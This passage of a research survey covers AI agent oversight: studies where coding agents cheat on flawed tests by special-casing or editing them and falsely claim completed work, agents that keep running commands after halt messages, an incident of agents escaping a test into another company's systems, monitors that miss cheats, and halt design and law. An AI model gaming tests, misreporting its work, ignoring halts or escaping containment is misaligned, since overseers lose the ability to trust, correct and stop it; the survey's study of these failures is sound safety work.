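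- In the conflicting version, the correct test stays and a second one demands a different result for the same input.

For the software repair tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the unrepaired code, and dropped a task if either one passed.

The models had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Passing a flawed test means breaking these instructions, so any pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is zero. Some models edited the tests. Others left the tests unedited but wrote code to get around them. GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any text, so one value could match two different strings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer the second time.

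GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. It cheated on 54% of the conflicting repairs, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting algorithm problems. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, though o3 still cheated in 33% of tasks under the strictest prompt. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still write special cases into the code.

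In the standard set-up, the prompt included an instruction to stop at a flawed test, but the harness gave the agent no way to do so. After each failed submission, the harness returned the errors and waited for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run immediately by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

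This exit provides oversight only if the model identifies the problem and flags it, after which the harness enforces the stop. A second model reading the transcript is an imperfect backup. Such monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on algorithm problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one case the monitor accepted an agent's claim that its change preserved compatibility with older software, although the change contradicted the task.

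### Newer models

In November 2026, Ghosh ran the altered algorithm problems on three of Anthropic's newer models (*Truthgate*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 runs (21.7%), Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120 (1.7%). The models cheated only by adding special cases to the code, and none passed a conflicting task, where a single special case isn't enough. These rates cannot be compared with ImpossibleBench's to show a trend, because the prompt and the number of submissions differed.

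Ghosh examined when 55 cheats occurred, these 46 and nine from runs in which the prompt announced an AI reviewer. About half came by the fourth turn, and in 16 of the 55 the model wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of failed tests in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. A rule that calls a person after five failures would therefore call too late in most of these runs.

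Adding a sentence to the prompt before the agent started worked better. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times without such a sentence. The count fell to 8 when the sentence announced an AI reviewer, to 6 when it announced either a human reviewer or a recording, and to 1 when it simply told the model not to special-case tests. These warnings caused no large loss of honest work, since Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 original tasks under each wording, compared with 29 without one.

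Tests of this kind have a weakness. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, point out that an agent faced with an obvious contradiction may reasonably treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it. Their own tasks look possible but are hard, and each environment offers a way to cheat. For example, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and a nearby file contains the coordinates. Average scores over ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. One category measures how far a model shifts its estimates to please the user, so the average is not purely a rate of cheating.

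In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to demonstrate its ability, and a checker rejected seven designs. The agent located a colleague's submission and wrote that it should not look at the file, then opened it in its next call. Teaching a model to notice an impasse may therefore not be enough to make it stop. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often helped but did not reliably prevent cheating.

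Training may partly explain why agents cheat. According to NIST, the US standards agency, models trained by reinforcement learning can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If a training task rewards passing tests and gives nothing for an honest report of failure, the model has no incentive to stop. *Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more as agents also more often invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a command-line tool that does not exist. Both habits could come from a general reluctance to admit what they don't know or can't do, though the correlation may have another cause. OpenAI disclosed cases in 2026 in which its agents went past limits meant to contain them while pursuing their tasks.

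### Asking when several actions are plausible

An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. KnowNo, a method for robots from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), instead uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to check a model's scores against examples with known answers.

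The language model first gives each candidate action a score between 0 and 1. In a set of n calibration examples, people have marked the correct action. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the scores that the model gave to the correct actions. The threshold is the kth lowest of these, where

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. In a new situation, every candidate that scores at least as high as the threshold passes. If exactly one passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

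Suppose the correct actions in nine examples scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For an error rate of 20%, k = 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.30.

| Request | Red mug | Blue mug | Glass | Bowl | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the mug" | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Asks which mug |
| "Bring me the blue mug" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Brings the blue mug |
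| "Bring me something for the flowers" | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | Asks, because nothing passes |

If the new situation resembles the nine examples, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It misses the threshold only if it comes lowest or second lowest, which happens two times in ten. The correct action passes at least 80% of the time, even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. When the scores are poor, more wrong candidates pass too, so the agent asks more questions.

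The first request resembles a tie in Soar, where several operators remain and no preference separates them, except that the robot slightly prefers the red mug. It asks anyway because the blue mug's score of 0.41 is also above the threshold. Fan and Lan cite this trigger as an example of the second-highest level on their scale, because it makes the robot ask automatically but does not adapt with experience.

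The guarantee is an average over many situations, so a robot could be right about nearly every mug and wrong about half the tools in a workshop and still meet its target. If the requests change, the calibration no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, and it doesn't cover errors in perception or movement, so the robot may choose the blue mug but pick up the wrong object.

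The guarantee also does not limit how many questions the robot asks. With nine examples and an error rate of 5%, k is zero, so no score is low enough to serve as a threshold and the robot has to ask every time. It needs at least 19 examples before it can act alone. In the published experiments, the method met its targets with 10–24% less human help than methods without a guarantee.

KnowNo is hard to apply to coding agents because they rarely have a short list of candidate actions, and many model providers do not return the scores it needs. It also does not test whether the task is possible. If the model gives a score of 0.95 to special-casing the invoice test, only that action passes the threshold and the agent carries it out. To prevent this, the calibration examples would have to include impossible tasks in which asking is the correct action.

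### How often a coding agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in around 9%. The agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

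The study also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
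| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about one in six interruptions, the user thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so users still do some of the loop detection themselves. In the largest group, users supplied information or corrections, some of which the agent could perhaps have asked for.

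The figures do not show that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent asks. The figures also rely on classifications made by Claude.

A benchmark can test whether agents ask questions at the right time by specifying in advance when they should ask. In their joint test of agents, Seah and colleagues included harmless but incomplete tasks, such as sending information to a person whose name matches several contacts. An agent passed if it asked for the missing detail or completed the task safely without it. It failed if it guessed and risked sending the information to the wrong person, or if it refused the task outright. Scoring both errors matters because a test that penalises only wrong guesses favours an agent that never does anything.

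### The costs of asking and stopping

An agent should ask a question when guessing would cost more on average than interrupting a person. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong file format, and each question takes $3 worth of a person's time. If a mistake costs $40 to correct, guessing costs $2 on average, so the agent should guess. If the wrong choice would destroy $2,000 worth of data, guessing costs $100 on average, so the agent should ask.

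Asking for help takes longer when nobody is there to answer. An agent can lose less time by collecting its questions at the start, or by working on other parts of the task while it waits.

Frequent requests for approval may also lead people to stop reading them. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can approve everything in advance. Anthropic found that newer users did this in about 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions in more than 40%. It interprets the increase as growing trust and a shift towards stepping in when something goes wrong, which fits the higher rate of interruptions among experienced users. But users may interrupt only after a harmful action, and the number of interruptions does not show how many problems they missed. Users may also approve requests manually without reading them.

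A harness can save people's attention by asking them to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would need approval for one or two of them. This works only if the harness identifies irreversible actions correctly. Some reversible actions, such as changing access rights, may also deserve a check.

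Giving up on a task too early is the opposite error to cheating. Even an agent that rarely makes this error can hand over more tasks unnecessarily than for good reason, if few tasks are impossible. For example, if 20 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and an agent flags 90% of those and 3% of the others, it hands over 18 impossible tasks and about 29 that it could have finished, so around 62% of its handovers are unnecessary. A test made up only of impossible tasks would not reveal this. In a small pilot, Ghosh told a 4-billion-parameter model to say so if the tests could not all pass, and it correctly reported failure in all 12 impossible runs, but an agent that always gives up would have had the same score.

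### What a handover should contain

The phrase that ends a run in Zhong and colleagues' experiment tells a person that something is wrong, but not what. A useful handover lets the person make the decision without reading the whole trajectory. For the invoice, it could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The obstacle | The specification says to round to the nearest cent, which gives $10.01 for this order. The test expects $10.02. |
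| What the agent tried | It ran the tests twice with the specified rule, and 41 of 42 passed both times. |
| The current state | The new rounding code is on a separate branch, and customers' invoices have not changed. |
| The decision needed | Which is right, the specification or the test? |
| The consequences | Correcting the test affects nothing else. Changing the rule would alter other invoices. |
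| How to resume | The session's identifier, the remaining budget and any deadline |

The harness should request such a report after every run, including those that seem successful. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the models what they had changed, why, and what the user should know. In all 55 cases of cheating, the model named the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases. A second model caught every cheat from the final reports alone and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. However, the question invites disclosure, and a model with more reason to hide a shortcut might answer differently.

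The model is well placed to write the explanation and the options, but the test results and the list of changes should come from the harness's record. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet altered a test to make it pass, ran it and then restored the original. The edit appeared in the log of tool calls but not in the final files. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but a person taking over still needs evidence for the particular run.

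An agent that chooses to stop can finish or undo a half-made change before it writes its handover report. An agent halted from outside may not have time to do that or write the report, so the harness should be able to assemble the report's factual parts without the model.

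## Interruption tests: whether running agents obey a halt or a changed instruction

An agent that reports an impossible task decides for itself when to stop. People also need to redirect or stop agents that would otherwise continue, for example when a user changes their mind or someone notices damage. Researchers have tested separately whether running agents follow a changed instruction and whether they obey a halt.

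### Changing the task halfway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench, a test in which a user changes a request while an agent is working on a website. It uses 165 existing tasks on five simulated sites, including a forum, a map and an online shop. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into a first request and a later message, in three ways:

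- Addition: the first request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- Revision: the first request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the first request includes an extra condition, and the message removes it.

The request and the user's later message together mean the same as the original task, so the original answer still applies. In one task, the agent has to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. After it has entered the starting point and requested a route, the user adds that the trip should start at Randyland, elsewhere in the city.

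To decide when to send the message, the researchers first let the agent work on the first request without interruption and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took 15 actions, the message arrived after the ninth.

They measured success as a function of the number of actions k that the agent has left after the message:

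SR(k) = (number of tasks with τᵢ ≤ k) / N

Here N is the number of tasks and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needs after the message to complete task i. For comparison, they also judged the uninterrupted runs, in which the agent never received the message, against the final request. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed without the message, then the share completed with it.

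| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions give the clearest evidence that agents used the message, because agents almost never succeeded without it. Retractions give the weakest evidence, because agents often found the right answer without the message, even though it was supposed to be necessary. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and giving the agent more actions after that helped little.

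Even the best model failed nearly half of the tasks. Some of these tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption. The researchers did not run the agents with the complete request from the start, so the test does not show how many failures the interruption caused.

The typical error was to acknowledge the change but keep using old results. In one run of the Pittsburgh task, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the old route. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering. An LLM agent has no equivalent of Soar's Goal Dependency Set, so it has to work out which earlier results the new message affects. A user who reads "Understood, starting from Randyland" therefore can't assume that the answer uses the new route.

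Zou and colleagues compared each interrupted run with the uninterrupted run on the same task to measure how much extra work a change caused. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but the models wrote more text, from 38 extra tokens per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku. Agents wrote the most extra text on tasks that they failed with or without the message. An addition rarely turned a success into a failure (one to five tasks per model). Sonnet had four such failures and took about 22 more actions in them on average.

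Another test split the missing information into three messages. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages and 42% with all three, while Mistral rose only from 3% to 14%. Each message supplied information the task required, so these gains do not show that interruptions themselves help an agent. DeepSeek completed one task fewer with three messages than with two, perhaps because the last message interfered with the information it had already received.

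The effect of timing is less clear. Opus completed 47% of tasks when an addition came a fifth of the way through the run and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet's completion rate fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late changes. However, their results contain several identical rows for different models, which suggests copying errors, so this conclusion needs another test.

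Every message in InterruptBench helped the agent complete its task. A halt prevents the agent from completing its task, so success on this benchmark is weak evidence that an agent will stop when told to.

### Asking an agent to stop

A server usually can't tell an agent from the person whose password it uses. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) therefore introduces the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text with which a server can ask any agent to leave or stop. Like robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages, the signal doesn't block programs that ignore it.

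The first tests concerned agents that had just connected to a server. Munirathinam gave five models the harmless task of checking its free disk space. The server's greeting contained a notice that automated access was prohibited and a request that AI agents disconnect. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B mostly produced unusable output, registered the notice in only three runs and withdrew in none of them.

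The agents distinguished this notice from milder ones. None withdrew when the greeting only warned them or asked them to slow down. But the request to slow down had no measurable effect on the number of commands, and no agent passed a warning on to its operator in 100 runs.

For the halt test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. After the first or second command, they received a message to stop, run no more commands and report what they had done. The message appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the runs, as if the server had sent it, and as a message in the conversation in the other half. Munirathinam later repeated the server version with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

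| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that mentioned it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The two OpenAI models mentioned the halt only when it was in the prompt, and they were no more likely to obey it there. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, usually the rest of the task, and then noted in the summary that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini behaved differently, but Munirathinam did not test it with a halt in the prompt, so the comparison between the two channels covers only two models from one company.

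The test for stopping was strict, counting even one more command as a failure. Munirathinam acknowledges that the agents may have been finishing a short, harmless task. An agent with hours of work left, or one sending payments, might react differently. Still, the message prohibited further commands, and the specification behind it rules out an unfinished task as a reason to continue.

Ignoring a halt in command output can also be the right response. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and files, a technique called prompt injection, and developers want models to treat such text as information, not orders. An agent that obeyed every halt it read would stop for anyone who could edit a file it opens. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his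 instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrator rights. An operator's halt therefore needs a channel that only authorised people can use.

The models in the halt test are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so an operator has to test the model in use. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, some newer than those in the halt test, in simulated workplaces where a user pressed them to do something unsafe. The agents behaved unsafely in 47% of runs, but failing to respond properly to an interruption was among the less common problems. In other experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but those experiments don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

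### Halts that need no agreement

Munirathinam also tested a harness that scans every tool result before the model sees it and ends the run if it finds the halt line. With six models on a mock task, the harness stopped all 120 runs, and the agents took no further action. When the models decided whether to stop, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's, and took 195 further actions in total.

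The code always ends the run once the line arrives, so the perfect score is not a finding about the models. The test confirms that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools, including several calls in one reply, and that it did not stop any of the 60 runs that contained no halt. But a harness that searches for a particular line has the same weakness as an obedient model, because anyone who can get that line into a tool result can stop the agent. A button that sends the halt directly to the harness avoids this.

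An enforced halt works because the model only requests actions, and ordinary software carries them out. Perez explains that operators can stop that software by ordinary means, whatever the model writes. Soar's stop command has the same advantage because it acts on the kernel.

The ways to enforce a halt differ in how much they stop:

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The harness ends the run | Further model calls and tool calls | Scripts the agent has started and jobs it has scheduled |
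| The operator shuts down the machine | Every program on that machine | Jobs on other machines |
| The owner of an account revokes the agent's credential, such as a password or digital key | New access to that account | Work with other credentials, and open sessions if the service does not check them again |
| The owner of a server closes the connection | Requests from the agent to that server | Work elsewhere, and requests the server has already accepted |

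The harness normally interrupts the agent between steps, much as PRS can interrupt a metalevel plan after each primitive action. If a tool call is already running, the halt has to wait until the call finishes, unless the harness has a separate way to cancel it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. As a server owner, Hugging Face could protect its systems without the agents' cooperation, but it had no control over the agents.

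### What an agent learns from interruptions

Interruptions can also change how an agent behaves later, if it learns from them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it loses the reward for going out. The robot may learn to stay inside even in good weather. Other agents might learn to disable the off switch, or to seek interruptions if these lead to rewards.

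Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in who chooses the action. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action a, and π′(a) the probability under the policy that the operator imposes, such as returning to the warehouse. While the operator is interrupting, the probability of action a is

θπ′(a) + (1 − θ)π(a),

where θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, even as θ approaches 1. The probability has to rise gradually. If the operator always took over as soon as the robot went outside, the robot could never find out what fetching a box is worth.

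Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of its next step. Q-learning, the method in Anderson and colleagues' grid experiment, assumes the best available action will follow. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action the agent takes next, even if the operator forced it.

Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes. It earns nothing for going outside, but it can then fetch a box for 10 points or return empty-handed for 0. The operator sends it back half the time, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value.

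- Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes out.
- Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5, so the robot stays in and sorts boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions, such as the agent continuing to try every action, and that Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be repaired by replacing the forced action in its calculation with one drawn from the agent's own policy. In the example, the repaired version would also value going outside at about 9.

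The proof relies on treating the interruption as a forced action in an otherwise unchanged world. If the robot's records instead showed that going outside sometimes leads to a shutdown with no reward, Q-learning would also lower its value estimate for going outside.

This work concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted and does not predict whether a prompted model will obey. The operator takes control of the robot without asking it to stop. GPT-4o's failure to stop did not come from earlier halts in the test, because each run started afresh and the model did not learn between runs. The theory becomes relevant to LLM agents when developers train them by reinforcement learning. If people interrupt some training runs and those runs earn no reward, training could favour behaviour that avoids interruption.

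### What a safe halt needs

Even a halt that always works can leave problems behind. Suppose an agent and its three subagents are converting 10,000 customer records to a new format. The agent has also scheduled 400 emails for six o'clock to tell customers about the change. At five, the operator halts the agent after noticing that the new format drops part of each address.

Ending the run does not cancel the emails, because the mail service sends them on its own schedule. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. The harness therefore needs a list of everything the agent has queued with other services, so that it can cancel or hold these jobs. It should also discard any tool calls the model has requested that have not yet run.

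A halt can also leave writes half finished. If the agent converts the records in batches of 500, the database can treat each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. If a halt then interrupts a batch, the database restores those 500 records to their old format. Earlier batches stay converted, so the operator also needs a backup or a program that reverses the conversion.

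Rolling back a transaction in the agent's database cannot undo a transfer at a bank. For payments, the harness can record each one before sending it and attach a unique number to the request. If the halt comes before the bank replies, the operator can look up the number with the bank to see whether the payment went through. If the bank ignores a second request with the same number, the agent can safely retry after it resumes.

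If the harness stops subagents before their parent, the parent may treat the stops as failures and start replacements. The harness should therefore first block new subagents, then stop the parent and its subagents, and finally check that no agents, or scripts they started, are still running.

If the operator wants the agent to continue after someone has fixed the format, the agent needs a checkpoint, a saved record from which the run can restart. The conversation may not show which batches the database completed, so a useful checkpoint also lists completed and cancelled actions, the versions of changed files, and the remaining budget.

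A halted agent should resume only with permission from someone who knows why it stopped. Many server programs restart automatically after a crash, and the same mechanism could restart a halted agent within seconds. The harness can prevent this by storing the halt status outside the process and checking it at every start. Before continuing, the agent should reread the records, since people may have changed them while it was stopped.

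Aviation has stricter rules for resuming. Perez recounts that the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. By the same standard, the conversion agent could resume once someone has shown on a copy of the data that the conversion preserves the addresses.

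Stopping a system may also be dangerous. In 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. But the engine supplied the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Other systems can depend on a running agent too, for example if it keeps a website up by adding servers when traffic rises. Before halting such an agent, the operator needs a person or a simpler program to take over its job.

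A controlled stop takes time, and an agent that is doing damage can do more of it before it halts. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to rest first, and operators need both options for agents. If an agent is converting records badly, the harness can let the current batch finish. If it is deleting records without permission, the operator should revoke its access immediately and repair any half-finished work afterwards. The model should not decide how much more work to do in either case. Munirathinam's specification lets an agent complete the minimal step needed to leave things safe, but a model could interpret that too broadly in order to finish its task.

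### Rules for stopping agents

Singapore organised an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026 that led to ten principles for managing agents. The principle of interruptibility is that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It divides the work as follows:

- Developers build the controls outside the agent's reasoning. They also provide ways to redirect an agent without ending the whole job, and steps between full operation and shutdown, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it or isolating it.
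- The organisations that use agents decide how serious a problem has to be before each step applies.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent works reverses the agent's effects where necessary.

A halt message in the prompt does not meet this standard on its own. The requirement to reverse actions is the hardest to meet, because an agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

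Unlike the principles, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that employers use to select job applicants, be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. Many coding agents would not count as high-risk. The rule was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

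Perez argues that the law must ensure a system can be stopped and also determine who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button but doesn't specify who may order its use, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. The Act separately requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but Perez finds the same gaps in that requirement.

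These questions are harder to answer for agents because no single party controls the whole system. In the customer-records example, the company that runs the agent can end the run, the model's provider can refuse further calls, and the mail service can cancel the emails. A customer may be the first to notice the missing address but cannot stop any part of the system.

Perez had two language models from different companies independently check about 1,400 incidents for stops, using a public database of harm involving AI. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, about 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving harm from information, such as deepfakes, mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80% figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are in general,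 because a system stopped in time may never cause an incident to report.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working means of stopping an agent at every place where someone could halt it. The proposal also includes emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. Because a stop can still fail, it adds backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage.

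## Rebuilding impasses and commitments in LLM agents

An operator halts an agent from outside. Soar, PRS and MIDCA also had points inside their reasoning where control passed to another level, and a designer could attach a question or a stop to those points. Several research groups have rebuilt parts of these mechanisms around language models. Fan and Lan's 2026 review compared the new versions with the originals.

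### How the review compares mechanisms

The review covers ten cognitive architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, MIDCA and the BDI model. It also covers eight families of general software for running agents, such as OpenHands, and 42 newer systems that mostly focus on one mechanism, such as memory or error recovery. Fan and Lan stopped collecting material on 26 July 2026.

The record for each mechanism covers the state it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what persists afterwards, how it handles failure, what it learns and how it limits resources. This detail is necessary because systems with the same label can work very differently. A "planner", for example, may write text, search a graph or hold an agent to a commitment.

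Each match between an old and a new mechanism then received two codes. The code for lineage runs from E1, where the modern source names the old architecture as the origin of the mechanism, to E4, where the two merely have a similar layout. The code for depth runs from D0 to D4:

| Depth | What the modern system has | Example for recovery from failure |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A prompt that mentions reflection |
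| D1 | A function with a similar role | A retry command |
| D2 | Explicit stored state | A checkpoint from which a run can resume |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically changes what happens next | A failure of a known type opens a separate branch |
| D4 | Experience that changes later control | The result of the branch changes how the software treats the next such failure |

The codes are independent. A system gets E1 and D1 if its developer cites Soar but adds only a retry command. Another could reach D4 even if its designers had never heard of Soar.

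The ratings are provisional because one person assigned them and nobody has yet recoded them independently. Fan and Lan also report only the deepest example they found of each mechanism, so their examples do not show how common each mechanism is in ordinary agent software. They do not claim their search was exhaustive, and they ran no experiments.

Their definition of a gap is also narrow. A combination counts as missing only if each of its parts already exists in some modern system, so a mechanism that nobody had rebuilt even in part would not appear on their list.

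### Missing connections

Fan and Lan found that most of the parts exist but that no system in their collection connects them as the old architectures did. Four of their findings concern impasses, commitments and stopping.

| Older mechanism | What separate LLM systems do | What no reviewed system does |
|---|---|---|
| Soar's impasses and substates | Match errors to remedies, try changes on a branch, learn from failed runs | Open a protected branch for each type of impasse, return a result of a fixed type and save it as a reusable rule |
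| BDI intentions | Keep goals and plans outside the prompt, backtrack when a plan goes wrong | Govern continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning in a way that works across domains |
| MIDCA's meta level | Evaluate finished trials and change the method for the next one | Let a diagnosis replace the planner or the stopping rule during the run |
| Resource limits in EPIC and uncertainty in Sigma, two other architectures | Schedule work by budget, or ask, verify or stop when unsure | Use one estimate of uncertainty to govern budgets, interruption and stopping together |

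The accounting agent illustrates the last row. A dollar limit would have stopped it after it spent a fixed amount, and a rule for uncertainty might have made it ask for help. If the two rules shared an estimate, each failed repair could have reduced the remaining budget, so the agent would have stopped sooner on a hopeless record than on a promising one.

In their review, Fan and Lan began with six missing combinations and removed one when they found GraSP, a system that combines stored skills. GraSP uses an ordinary agent loop if its confidence in the retrieved skills is low. Otherwise, it arranges them in a graph and checks conditions before and after each one. If a check fails, it tries a limited set of repairs. If those fail, it replans the whole task or returns to the ordinary loop.

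### PALADIN: from an error to a remedy

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, rebuilt the step that links a type of failure to a response. They inserted errors such as timeouts and malformed outputs into recorded runs, and had GPT-5 rewrite each run from the point of failure to include a recovery. They then trained smaller models on more than 50,000 of these runs.

PALADIN also has a list of at least 55 example failures, each with a remedy. When a tool fails during a run, the software compares the observed failure f with every stored failure fᵢ and selects the one with the smallest distance,

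k = argminᵢ d(f, fᵢ).

It then applies remedy k, which may be to retry, reformat the call, switch tools or end the task. With this method, the accounting agent might have responded to the formatting error by switching tools or ending the task early.

The table shows results on the main test. A false success is a failure that the agent reported as a success.

| Model | Failures recovered, original model → PALADIN | PALADIN without the list | False successes, original model → PALADIN |
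|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% → 90% | 61% | 71% → 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38% → 95% | 73% | 43% → 5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% → 96% | 81% | 40% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% → 80% | 49% | 82% → 19% |

Both the training and the list helped, but the trained Gemma and Llama models still falsely claimed success after almost one in five failures, so an overseer could not rely on their reports.

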